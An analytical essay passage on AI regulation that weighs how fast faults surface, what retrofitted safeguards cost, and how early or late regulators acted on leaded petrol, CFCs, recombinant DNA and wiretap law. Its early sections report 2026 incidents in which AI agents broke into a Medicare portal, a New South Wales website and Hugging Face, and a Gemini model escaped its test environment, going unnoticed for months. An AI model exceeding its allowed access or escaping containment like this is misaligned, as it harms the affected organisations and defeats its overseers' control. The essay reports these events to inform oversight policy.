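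When a company runs an AI model on its own computers, the model's users are easier to trace than Log4j's were, because the company knows which customers have accounts. It may not know who uses the products those customers build. If anyone can download a model's weights, listing everyone who has the model would be just as hard as it was for Log4j.

### What organisations know about their AI

There is little public evidence on how much AI use goes unrecorded. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports a survey by the security company ArmorCode in which 86 percent of security leaders claimed to have a complete inventory of their organisation's AI. This figure measures the leaders' confidence, and some of them are probably wrong, because they can't count tools that staff have never mentioned. A better study would compare an organisation's inventory with its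 network traffic and spending.

Governments have begun to publish information about their own use of AI. Australian agencies issue statements on how they use it, and a public tracker reproduces these statements and marks wording that comes from a template. The tracker labels Professional Services Review's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* as shared with 18 other agencies. The statement's passages on privacy, security and accountability mostly state principles. Such a statement gives citizens an official to complain to, but an engineer looking for every copy of a faulty model would need a list of products and versions.

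Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* also contains template passages, and the agency has committed to reviewing it at least once a year. Organisations can be exposed to AI they never bought, as Services Australia was in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal. Even a perfect inventory of the agency's own AI would not have helped, because the agent belonged to someone else.

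Even a government that knows where every system is could miss effects that are spread thinly. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people keep picking and packing them. The pace of the work and the number of paid hours may change, but employment statistics don't capture this because nobody loses a job. Robot counts don't fill the gap, because they give the number of industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers but not the tasks the robots took over. The paper concedes that data on robots run by general AI models are still sparse. Employment statistics would also miss an AI office assistant that takes over half of a clerk's work.

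Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, extends the point to AI harm in general. He thinks the worst harms often come from several parties interacting, so that no single model or decision is to blame, and that they may appear long after the cause. In his view, regulation can make this worse by pushing risky activity into places where fewer people are watching, and by teaching companies to satisfy the formal categories of a rule without reducing the harm. If he is right, a badly chosen early rule could delay the discovery of the next problem. But Paz offers no data, and his claims about untraceable harm are hard to test because neither tracing a harm to its source nor failing to trace it would refute them.

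### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Delays in detection can be measured for several incidents in 2026. The best documented is the break-in at the Medicare portal, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to the portal and retrieved public and non-public files on 18 June US time (19 June in Australia). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

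OpenAI's security team took nearly eight weeks to document the incident, in a review of past agent runs. The company took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. Its email reached an inbox for public tip-offs at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff opened it the following afternoon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, the minister responsible admitted that the inbox attracted hoaxes and that the agency checked it only once a day. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

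For about a third of those 84 days, therefore, OpenAI knew and had not yet said so, a delay that reporting laws could shorten. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare one. The framework puts incidents that affect a third party on a slower track. This gives the victim time to fix the weakness, but the published list then leaves out some of the cases outsiders would most want to know about.

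Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, suffered a much larger attack on 11–13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Cross also mentions a Google Gemini model that got out of its test environment in May and reached real systems, which Google confirmed in September.

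OpenAI's review then found more cases. On 29 September the company discovered that its agents had entered a New South Wales government website in June and read non-public historical data on bushfires, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting.

| Incident | Date of event | Date noticed | Date disclosed | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
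| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September, to the agency | 84 days |
| New South Wales website (OpenAI) | June | 29 September | 2 October | 3 to 4 months |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | by 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | from April | by 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
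| Google's test breach | May | by September | September | 3 to 5 months |

People noticed the Hugging Face attack unusually quickly, and it was also by far the most conspicuous of the intrusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 agents took part. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that it remains the most severe case OpenAI has found. The quieter intrusions took months to come out. This is roughly what Star and Ruhleder would predict, since nothing at the Medicare portal stopped working.

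In OpenAI's cases, the agents' behaviour was on record all along, but nobody had read the records. The company could find the Medicare break-in two months later only because it had kept the evidence, among what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Better logs and agent identities, which many advocates of early safeguards want, would not by themselves have helped OpenAI discover the behaviour sooner. They would help a victim more, by showing whose agent had been in its systems.

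These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because they come only from incidents that somebody has found. OpenAI is still working back through its records "month by month" (quoted in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*), and any older case that turns up will have a longer delay. By early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations, but that figure overstates the number of break-ins. According to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, OpenAI sends a notice whenever it sees a possible weakness, so a notice does not mean that a system was compromised.

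A more serious limit is that all the incidents in the table happened during tests or training. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the June intrusions in "internal training and evaluation". Premise 2 is about systems already in wide use, and none of these cases shows a fault going unnoticed in an ordinary product. The incidents may exaggerate the problem, because the Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of a public model and had no paying customer who might have complained. They may also understate it, because a developer running its own agents on its own computers is unusually well placed to see what they do. Once thousands of customers run agents, each customer sees only a small part of the records. Developers have published much less about how customers' agents behave than about the incidents in their own laboratories.

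### Whether wide use exposes faults sooner

There is a good argument that wide use reveals faults faster. A rare fault may never appear in a small trial, but a popular product has millions of users who might encounter it and complain. On this view, holding a technology back until somebody proves it safe also delays evidence about its faults.

A simple calculation shows how much of this is right. Suppose that a system goes wrong once in every million uses, and that when it does, there is one chance in a hundred that somebody recognises the fault and reports it. With 10,000 uses a day, the first report comes after about 27 years on average. With 10 million uses a day, it comes after ten days. In general, if p is the chance that a use goes wrong, N the number of uses per day and d the chance that somebody notices, then

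average days until the first report = 1 / (p × N × d)

average number of faults by then = 1 / d.

Wide use greatly shortens the wait. But N does not appear in the second line, so in both cases the fault occurs about a hundred times before anyone reports it. For a harmless fault, such as a garbled reply, the faster discovery is well worth having. For a fault that could kill people, the number of occurrences matters more than the number of days, and that number falls only if each occurrence is more likely to be noticed. The calculation also holds only if uses are independent, and they are not for a flaw like Log4j's, which attackers can exploit everywhere at once when they learn of it.

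Wide use doesn't guarantee that a fault will be noticed early, though it may raise the chance, since a popular system attracts researchers and critics as well as users. Log4j's code was open for anyone to read and ran in millions of systems, yet the flaw lasted eight years. In the three weeks after it was publicized, far more people examined the code, though the number of users hardly changed, and researchers reported four more vulnerabilities.

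OpenAI similarly began its broad review after the Hugging Face attack, and the review uncovered the intrusions in Australia. Without such a conspicuous attack, the less visible intrusions might have stayed hidden much longer. OpenAI is using AI to help search some 50 petabytes of records, and says the work costs more than $500,000 a day. Services Australia could not have searched those records itself because they belonged to OpenAI, and it learned of the break-in only when OpenAI told it.

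## What it costs to add safeguards afterwards

Premise 3 is that a safeguard costs more to add afterwards than to include from the start. The retrofit ratio is the first cost divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means that waiting adds no cost, and a ratio of 5 means that a safeguard that would have cost £1 million at the start costs £5 million to add later.

People quote ratios from about 1 to well over 100. Some of this spread reflects real differences between technologies, but some of the best-known figures measure something else or rest on very little data.

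### Heat pumps and house walls

Houses give the cleanest comparison, because a builder and a retrofitter can aim at exactly the same result. The consultancies Currie & Brown and AECOM priced both building to a higher standard and retrofitting to it in *The costs and benefits of tighter standards for new buildings* (2019), a report for the Committee on Climate Change, which advises the UK government on cutting emissions. They took a semi-detached house that met the minimum English standard and had a gas boiler, and estimated what it would cost to heat it with an electric heat pump instead.

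Fitting the heat pump during construction in 2020 added about £2,500. Fitting it in 2030 cost about £9,000, because the owner also needed new radiators, a hot water tank and wall repairs, and had to find a contractor. The retrofit ratio is about 3.6. The consultants also priced a house with a heat pump and so little heat loss that it hardly needs heating. Passive House Plus' *New housing should be to passive house standard* reports that the Committee put the extra cost of building to that standard at around £4,800. Reaching it by retrofit cost over £26,000, more than five times as much. For the two kinds of office in the study, the ratio ranged from about 3 to 10.

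These costs are modelled, and the retrofit figure leaves out extra floor insulation, which would have added more than £8,000 for a negligible saving in heat. Including it would have raised the ratio to about 7. The ratio also excludes any harm done before the retrofit. Over 60 years, the house that gets its heat pump ten years late emits 9 to 10 tonnes more carbon than the one that had it from the start.

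The argument for waiting until technology gets cheaper is weak in this case, since the consultants expected the cost of installing a heat pump to fall by only 4 to 5 percent between 2020 and 2025. That saving is tiny compared with the roughly £6,500 that the retrofit adds. Computing prices can fall much faster, so the argument could be stronger for a safeguard that mainly uses computing power.

A high ratio also doesn't show that a safeguard is worth having, because one that would cost five times as much later may still not be worth its price at the start. None of the packages in the study saved money over the life of the house unless the consultants also counted the value of the carbon saved.

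The study's most useful finding for the debate about early action is that fitting larger radiators throughout a new home adds £150 to £500 and takes £1,500 to £5,500 off the cost of a later heat pump. Heat pumps work best with cooler water than a gas boiler supplies, so they need larger radiators to give off enough heat. A larger radiator costs about £30 more than a standard one, and the builder pays about £240 for installation either way. For the semi-detached house, the cost of the retrofit falls from £9,000 to about £6,300.

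A builder who fits the larger radiators only has to foresee that the future heating system will probably run at a lower temperature, and doesn't have to choose the system. That makes premise 4, about present knowledge, much easier to satisfy.

### Eleven dollars or four

Advocates of early safeguards might cite American figures from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020), which summarises a study of protection against natural disasters. Adopting the latest building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent, compared with 1990 standards, and adds only about 1 percent to construction costs. Retrofitting private buildings saves $4 for every $1 spent.

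The benefit-cost ratios of 11 for building codes and 4 for retrofits are for different protection, because the codes apply to all new buildings and the retrofits to selected old ones. The hazards differ too, as the Institute's breakdown shows. Dividing 11 by 4 therefore doesn't show that retrofitting costs 2.75 times as much.

| Hazard | Saved per $1 by adopting modern codes | Saved per $1 by retrofitting buildings |
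|---|---|---|
| River flooding | $6 | $6 |
| Hurricane wind | $10 | $6 |
| Earthquake | $12 | $13 |
| Wildfire | no figure | $2 |
| All together | $11 | $4 |

Wildfire retrofits account for much of the gap. The Institute put the cost of protecting 2.5 million homes near wildland at between $53 billion and $240 billion, and the overall figure of $4 saved for every $1 spent uses the higher estimate. The other retrofits cost $279 billion and save about $1,770 billion, or a little over $6 for every $1.

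For earthquakes, retrofitting does slightly better than the codes, probably because engineers can choose to fix only the weakest existing buildings, such as blocks of flats with a flimsy ground floor, whereas a code raises the cost of every new building in the area. Waiting therefore lets people learn where the safeguard is needed, an advantage that the retrofit ratio leaves out.

The Institute also found that designing new buildings to exceed the codes saves $4 for every $1 spent, the same as retrofitting. The first safeguards in a design seem to be much better value than further ones. An advocate of early action can fairly argue for cheap, well-understood protection in the original design, but the case weakens as the list of early safeguards grows.

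### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered changes to control rooms, instruments, emergency plans and operator training at plants already running and plants under construction. The industry calls such changes backfits.

The bills grew so large that the US Department of Energy funded a study of regulation's role in them, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis of the Role of Regulation in the Escalation of Capital Additions* (1989). Capital additions are what an owner spends on equipment after a plant opens. Japanese companies faced similar bills after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Eight companies whose reactors had shut down spent up to $1 billion per reactor and an estimated $17 billion in total, according to the trade publication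 Utility Dive.

Sums like these are hard to turn into a retrofit ratio, because that would require separating new safeguards from other spending and then estimating what the same safeguards would cost in a plant still being designed. For some of the changes after Three Mile Island, the second figure is hypothetical, because engineers learned from the accident that the changes were needed. Premise 3 compares the cost of including safeguards from the start with the cost of adding them later, but the first option exists only when premise 4 holds and somebody knows at the start what to build.

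The American programme shows why retrofits, or "backfits", can be expensive even when a regulator has strong powers. If each plant has its own design, engineers have to work out much of the change again at each site. In 1981 the Commission set up a senior committee to review backfits that applied to several or all plants, and a separate system for backfits to features found at only one plant. It also began requiring a written analysis of each backfit's expected costs and safety benefits. According to Congress's audit office, the GAO, staff still imposed some backfits outside the new procedures, partly because they and their managers disagreed about what counted as a backfit.

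### Boehm's curve

Software engineers make a similar claim to premise 3. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, reported in 1976 that mistakes cost more to fix the longer they stay in a system, and his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics* made the claim famous. Its best-known chart, drawn from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before the software reaches the customer. The reasoning is plausible because one wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of manual.

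Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for evidence that problems cost more to fix later and found surprisingly little. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related papers. They identified nine sources that drew on real projects, and for most of these, nobody could still check the original numbers. A 2004 paper on NASA projects listed nine "studies" of how costs rise, but only Boehm's had real data. Several of the others were made-up teaching examples, and the one with the steepest rise, a thousandfold, gave no source.

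Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in fields such as banking, medical devices and aviation. The developers had logged their working time and recorded when each defect was introduced and removed. To estimate the time per fix, the researchers divided the time developers spent on a review or test by the number of defects removed during it.

The typical fix took minutes at every stage. A requirements mistake took a median of 13 minutes to fix when the team caught it in the first review, 10 minutes in the first code tests and 24 minutes in the final system test. A coding mistake took 10 minutes in review and 16 in acceptance testing. In the study's tables, late fixes took about 0.7 to 3 times as long as early ones, although one passage in the text gives a figure of up to 4.37. The only statistically significant increase was for planning mistakes,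 which took three times as long to fix when found in the first code tests. The slowest tenth of fixes did not take drastically longer at later stages either.

All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers review their work early and often. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The teams removed 44 percent of their defects before they began coding. Perhaps late fixes were easy because early reviews had already caught the mistakes that would have become hard to fix, in which case the result partly supports early action. Most of the projects were also small. The median team had six people, and the median project lasted about two months. Boehm himself had found a flatter curve for small projects.

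The more serious limit for premise 3 is that the study covered only fixes made before delivery, when there is one copy of the software, its developers control it, and nobody depends on it. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM have reported that fixing defects after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing them early, though they did not publish the data. In the better-documented case of the Log4j flaw, installing the patch everywhere took far more work than writing it.

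Menzies and colleagues accept that the old rule may still hold for what they call baseline architecture, the basic design that everything else rests on. They give the example of an aircraft carrier, where a bad decision about the ship's design may be too expensive to reverse, but programmers can keep revising the software for the radar displays as long as the connections between the two are well defined.

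### Adding security to Internet routing

The money needed to add safeguards to the Internet's routing system mattered less than the number of people who had to act. The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. The first version of BGP dates from 1989, when the Internet mostly connected universities, laboratories and government bodies, and many of the engineers who ran it knew each other. They needed a protocol to keep the fast-growing Internet connected, and the one they designed had no way to check whether a network was entitled to the addresses it announced.

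The weakness later caused outages. In 1997 a small American provider mistakenly announced routes to much of the Internet and disrupted traffic widely. In 2008 Pakistan's national telecoms company tried to block YouTube within Pakistan but took it offline in much of the world for about two hours.

The main repair is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the registries that hand out Internet addresses began to offer widely in 2011. A holder of addresses signs a statement naming the network allowed to announce them, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with it. RPKI works alongside BGP, so nobody had to replace the old protocol. Even so, signed statements did not cover half of the routes in the older and larger part of the address system until 2024, about 13 years after the registries started offering RPKI and 35 years after the first version of BGP.

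Adoption was slow largely because the benefits went to others. A company that signs its addresses gains little until other networks check the signatures. An operator that checks signatures mostly protects other companies' addresses, and may cut off its own customers if it makes a mistake. Progress sped up around 2020 because several of the largest carriers, which handle traffic for many smaller networks, began to reject conflicting announcements.

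RPKI confirms only where a route begins. A separate standard, published in 2017, lets networks verify the whole path an announcement has taken, but every network along the path has to take part, and hardly any use it. By contrast, RPKI helps a little as each network joins, and it has reached about half of its target.

Even so, the retrofit ratio for routing could be quite low in money. Checking signatures would have strained the routers of 1989, and nobody then issued certificates for blocks of addresses. Building security into the first version might have cost more than adding it twenty years later, and engineers might have chosen a simpler protocol instead. The early designers could perhaps have left room for security at little cost, as a builder does by fitting larger radiators.

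### What makes the ratio high or low

A simple formula shows why software before delivery and houses after construction give such different results. Suppose that working out a safeguard costs D, whenever somebody does it. Including it in each copy of a product costs b, and adding it to each existing copy costs r. With n copies,

retrofit ratio = (D + n × r) / (D + n × b).

Suppose D is £1 million, b is £100 and r is £500. With 100 copies, the ratio is 1.04, because the design work makes up nearly all of the cost. With a million copies, it is almost 5, close to r divided by b. If one operator can update every copy at once, n is effectively 1 and the ratio stays near 1 however many people use the product. Facebook was already sending out a new version of its 1.5-gigabyte program every day, in about 30 minutes, according to a report that Menzies and colleagues cite.

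Adding a safeguard later costs more, relative to building it in, when it has to be fitted into a physical structure. Consultants found that external blinds cost about £650 on a new flat and £3,600 or more on an existing one if the windows needed refitting so that they could still open. Retrofitting many copies of a design also costs more when the copies differ, because engineers have to repeat some of the design work for each one, as they did at American nuclear plants.

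The formula assumes that every owner complies, but owners often don't. According to the Committee on Climate Change's *UK housing*, cuts in emissions from the UK's 29 million homes have stalled. The consultants doubted that people in fairly new houses would accept the trouble of a retrofit, because it had been hard to interest even the owners of much draughtier ones. When many owners must act, the time a retrofit takes and the share of copies it never reaches may matter more than its price.

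### Where AI falls on the scale

No single retrofit ratio can apply to AI, because its parts differ in these respects. The placements below are based on analogy with the older cases, not on measured costs.

| Part of the technology | Who has to act | Closest older case | Likely retrofit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that runs on its developer's computers | the developer | software before delivery | near 1 for added filters and monitoring, higher for changes to training |
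| Model whose weights anyone can download | everyone who holds a copy | Log4j | high, with many copies out of reach |
| Protocols that connect AI agents | the parties at both ends of a connection | Internet routing | perhaps modest in money, but slow |
| Chips | the owner of each chip | house walls | very high for new circuitry, low for updates to built-in software |

Premise 3 is weakest for models that run on their developer's computers, since one new filter protects every customer at once. It is stronger for safeguards that depend on how the developer trained the model, since adding one may mean repeating an expensive training run. A safety change that alters a model's responses could also break customer workflows like the Pentagon's, even when the update costs the developer little.

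Downloadable models are harder to fix after release than Log4j in one respect. Most organisations that ran Log4j wanted the patch because the flaw put them in danger. Someone who downloads a model and prefers it without safeguards has no reason to install an update that adds them, so no amount of spending on engineering will get safeguards into that person's copy.

The routing case suggests that how quickly a safeguard for agent protocols spreads may depend on whether it does any good before everyone has adopted it, and whether a few large companies carry enough of the traffic to make it a condition of doing business. AI has several companies of that size, so a retrofit could go faster than RPKI did if they agree on it.

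Nobody can add a missing circuit to a finished chip, so the only retrofit is to replace it. But data centre owners replace their chips within years, whereas the study of houses assumed a life of 60 years, and many walls last longer. If a regulator can wait for the next generation of hardware, adding the safeguard then costs about as much as it would have at first, and the main loss from the delay is the harm done until the old chips leave service. The Institute's researchers list a similar question about buildings as unanswered, namely how cost-effective it would be to strengthen them bit by bit during normal maintenance.

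### The retrofits that nobody counts

All this evidence comes from cases that someone chose to record, and people record painful retrofits more often than easy ones. Three Mile Island and Log4j each led to official reports, but a safety patch that installs itself overnight usually leads to none, and few people would think of it as a retrofit. Anyone who collects famous examples will therefore overestimate the average cost ratio. Boehm's curve is a reason for caution, because engineers cited its hundredfold increase for decades on the evidence of a few old projects.

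Retrofit ratios also leave out safeguards that were built early and never needed. The National Institute of Building Sciences describes a California brewery whose owner spent $11 million strengthening it just before the 1994 earthquake and saved $2 billion. Such stories omit owners who spent as much and never had an earthquake. The Institute's benefit-cost ratios include those owners, because they compare the cost of protecting all the buildings with the losses expected across all of them. This makes the ratios much better evidence than the brewery. Retrofit ratios have no such correction. Even if retrofitting a safeguard costs five times as much as building it early, building ten early costs twice as much as retrofitting the only one that turns out to be necessary.

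Other omissions push the measured ratio down. Safeguards that would cost too much to retrofit are never added, so a comparison of completed retrofits with original designs misses them. The consultants dropped floor insulation from the British house because it would have cost too much, and the American study priced hurricane protection for older homes only where it would be most cost-effective.

For software, the biases that exaggerate the ratio seem to have been stronger, at least for faults found before delivery. For buildings, the published figures may well be too low. To get a better estimate for AI, somebody would have to list the safeguards that engineers proposed when a system was new and track all of them, including those the developer rejected and those it built but never needed. The cost analyses that the American nuclear regulator began to require in 1981 provide part of such a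 record, but they cover only proposed backfits, not the precautions already in the original designs.

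## When regulators acted early and when they acted late

Premise 4 is that present knowledge is enough to choose useful safeguards, and premise 5 is that acting early and wrongly does less harm than acting late. Few AI rules are old enough to have clearly succeeded or failed, so both sides argue from older technologies. Governments let leaded petrol spread for half a century before they removed it. They acted sooner on chemicals that destroy ozone, genetic engineering, and steam engines on British roads. The United States also legislated early on digital tape recorders and police access to phone networks. Only two of these five early measures turned out well.

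### Leaded petrol

In 1921, General Motors researchers discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol improved engine performance (Michigan Public, 2021). Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In 1924, workers who made the additive began to die. The Nation counts five deaths at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, while The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* counts six there and another 11 at General Motors and DuPont plants.

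Officials reacted quickly. New York's Board of Health banned sales of leaded petrol in 1924, and in 1925 Ethyl, the company that sold it, took it off the market until the US Surgeon General could hold a conference. According to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told the conference that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". An expert committee then examined some 250 drivers and garage workers over about seven months. In January 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to keep studying the question as use of the fuel grew. Sales resumed, and for the next forty years the industry paid for most of the research into the additive's effects.

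Collingridge counted leaded petrol among the problems that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. But Henderson had foreseen it by 1925, and sales had already stopped, so the government had a warning and a good chance to act. It had no proof of harm, and it looked for proof in a study that was far too short to detect slow poisoning.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began removing lead from gasoline with a rule in January 1973. It acted partly to protect health, but lead also interfered with the emission controls the government had just started to require on new cars (EBSCO, *Leaded gasoline ban*). The United States had removed nearly all the lead by 1986 and banned the rest for road vehicles in 1996. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than 75 percent, according to Type Investigations (2000). Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline, used up its stock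 in July 2021.

This case supports premise 5. If the committee had recommended a ban and lead had proved harmless, drivers would have put up with worse engines or more expensive fuel. The committee did not recommend a ban, and a 1985 EPA study cited by Type Investigations estimated that lead-related heart disease had killed as many as 5,000 Americans each year before the phase-out.

### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

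In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the loss.

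The signatories agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century, a compromise that would not have been enough. But the treaty also required expert reviews at least every four years, and it let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on listed chemicals for every member without a new round of ratification. In 1990 the members used this power to set a phase-out deadline of 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

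The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites United Nations estimates that acting on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These estimates come from models of a world in which CFC use continued, so they are less certain than a count of cases. The treaty also led many manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and governments had to amend the treaty again in 2016 to cut those too.

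Whether Montreal counts as early action depends on the starting point. Governments acted before anyone had shown that ozone loss was harming people, but 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning and about half a century after CFCs went on sale. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that a newly discovered way of causing harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does. CFCs were an old technology with a newly discovered way of causing harm, so by Parson's standard Montreal was fast. It helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and that the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements.

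### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues around the world to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments, in which researchers splice genes from one organism into another. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, though nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was. At a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, scientists agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited some experiments.

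Further research suggested that the weakened bacteria used in the laboratory did not survive well outside it. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few or no special precautions. Congress had considered several bills on the subject but passed none, so the NIH could change its rules without waiting for new legislation.

The precautions hampered some research while they lasted. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work in a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, because the rules required the highest level of containment for human DNA. The team failed, while Genentech, a new company that built the gene from chemicals and so avoided that requirement, succeeded the same year.

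Asilomar is good evidence for premise 5, since the guidelines were easy to relax and delayed some laboratories by months or a few years. It is little evidence for or against premise 4, because although no disaster followed, there might have been none without the guidelines either. Parson suggests that when knowledge is this poor, a risk assessment may be partly a ritual that makes people comfortable with a gamble.

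### Three early laws that fitted badly

By the 1860s heavy steam engines were hauling loads along British roads, damaging the surface and frightening horses. Parliament understood these dangers well. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited the engines to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878 but kept the speed limits. When light motor cars arrived from the Continent in the 1890s, the law treated them as locomotives, until an Act of 1896 exempted vehicles under three tons from the locomotive rules and allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

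The Locomotive Acts can't have done much harm to cars before the late 1880s, because there were hardly any to restrict. People sometimes blame the Acts for Britain's late start in making cars, but French and German makers also had other advantages. The larger loss, which nobody can measure, may have been the lighter and faster steam vehicles that British engineers never developed.

The American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was out of date much sooner. Record companies feared digital tape recorders because each copy was as good as the original and could itself be copied. Congress required consumer digital recorders to include a system that allowed copying from an original but not from a copy, and charged makers a small royalty on recorders and blank media. The Act did not cover general-purpose computers, which people were using to copy music by the end of the decade. In 1999 a federal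 appeals court ruled that a portable MP3 player fell outside the Act, partly because it took its songs from a computer's hard drive. Napster, a service for swapping songs over the Internet, opened the same year.

Congress had therefore foreseen the danger but regulated the wrong device. The mistake did little direct harm, since few consumers bought digital tape recorders, but the law did almost nothing about the copying that followed. If Congress had also covered computers, it might have slowed a far more important industry to protect a smaller one.

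The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) is a more troubling case for people who want safeguards built in early. Police feared that digital switches and mobile phones would prevent them from carrying out court-approved wiretaps. Congress required phone companies to design their networks so that they could isolate a suspect's calls and hand them over. It also authorised $500 million to help adapt older equipment. In 2005 the communications regulator extended the requirement to broadband and Internet phone services. Engineers warned that intruders could use the same access.

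In late 2024, press reports and US officials said that hackers they linked to the Chinese state had broken into several American telecoms companies. According to those accounts, the hackers reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps and copied some information that police had requested. They also got into other parts of the networks, so the wiretap systems were not the only weakness. But although CALEA had worked as Congress intended for thirty years, the wiretap access it required also gave attackers a valuable target.

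### How long a wrong decision lasts

Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to correct, and the six cases differ greatly in how long it took to change course.

| Decision | Was the danger real? | Who could change the decision | First major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let leaded petrol back on sale, 1926 | yes | governments at any level | after 47 years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | yes | two-thirds of its members | after 3 years, to tighten it |
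| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | no sign of it | the NIH | after 2 years, to loosen them |
| Locomotive Act, 1865 | yes, from heavy steam engines | Parliament | partly after 13 years, fully for light vehicles after 31 |
| Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | yes, but mostly from computers | Congress | none |
| CALEA, 1994 | yes, police could have lost access | Congress, and the regulator in part | after 11 years, to extend it |

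The Montreal Protocol and the recombinant DNA guidelines both had a standing body that kept reviewing the evidence and could act on it without a new law or treaty. The other decisions stayed in place until somebody persuaded a legislature or an agency to reopen them. This fits Parson's advice that early controls should include the power to adjust them. It could also be a coincidence, or the result of a small group of experts who mostly trusted one another.

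Only the recombinant DNA guidelines became much looser within a few years, and the NIH had an unusual reason to loosen them. It funded the scientists whose work the rules slowed, and those scientists complained. Police benefit from the access that CALEA requires, while phone users bear the risk of intrusion, and most of them do not know the access exists. A formally adjustable AI rule may therefore still last too long if the people it burdens have no influence over the agency that administers it.

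### Counting false alarms

Opponents of precaution often say that it makes governments regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report about warnings that governments ignored, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this happens. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution for an earlier volume, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, including people from industry and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

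They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and finally on journal articles.

| Verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
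| The danger was real | 28 | acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had looked at only some of the risks | 7 | nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the US government's reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent justified precaution.

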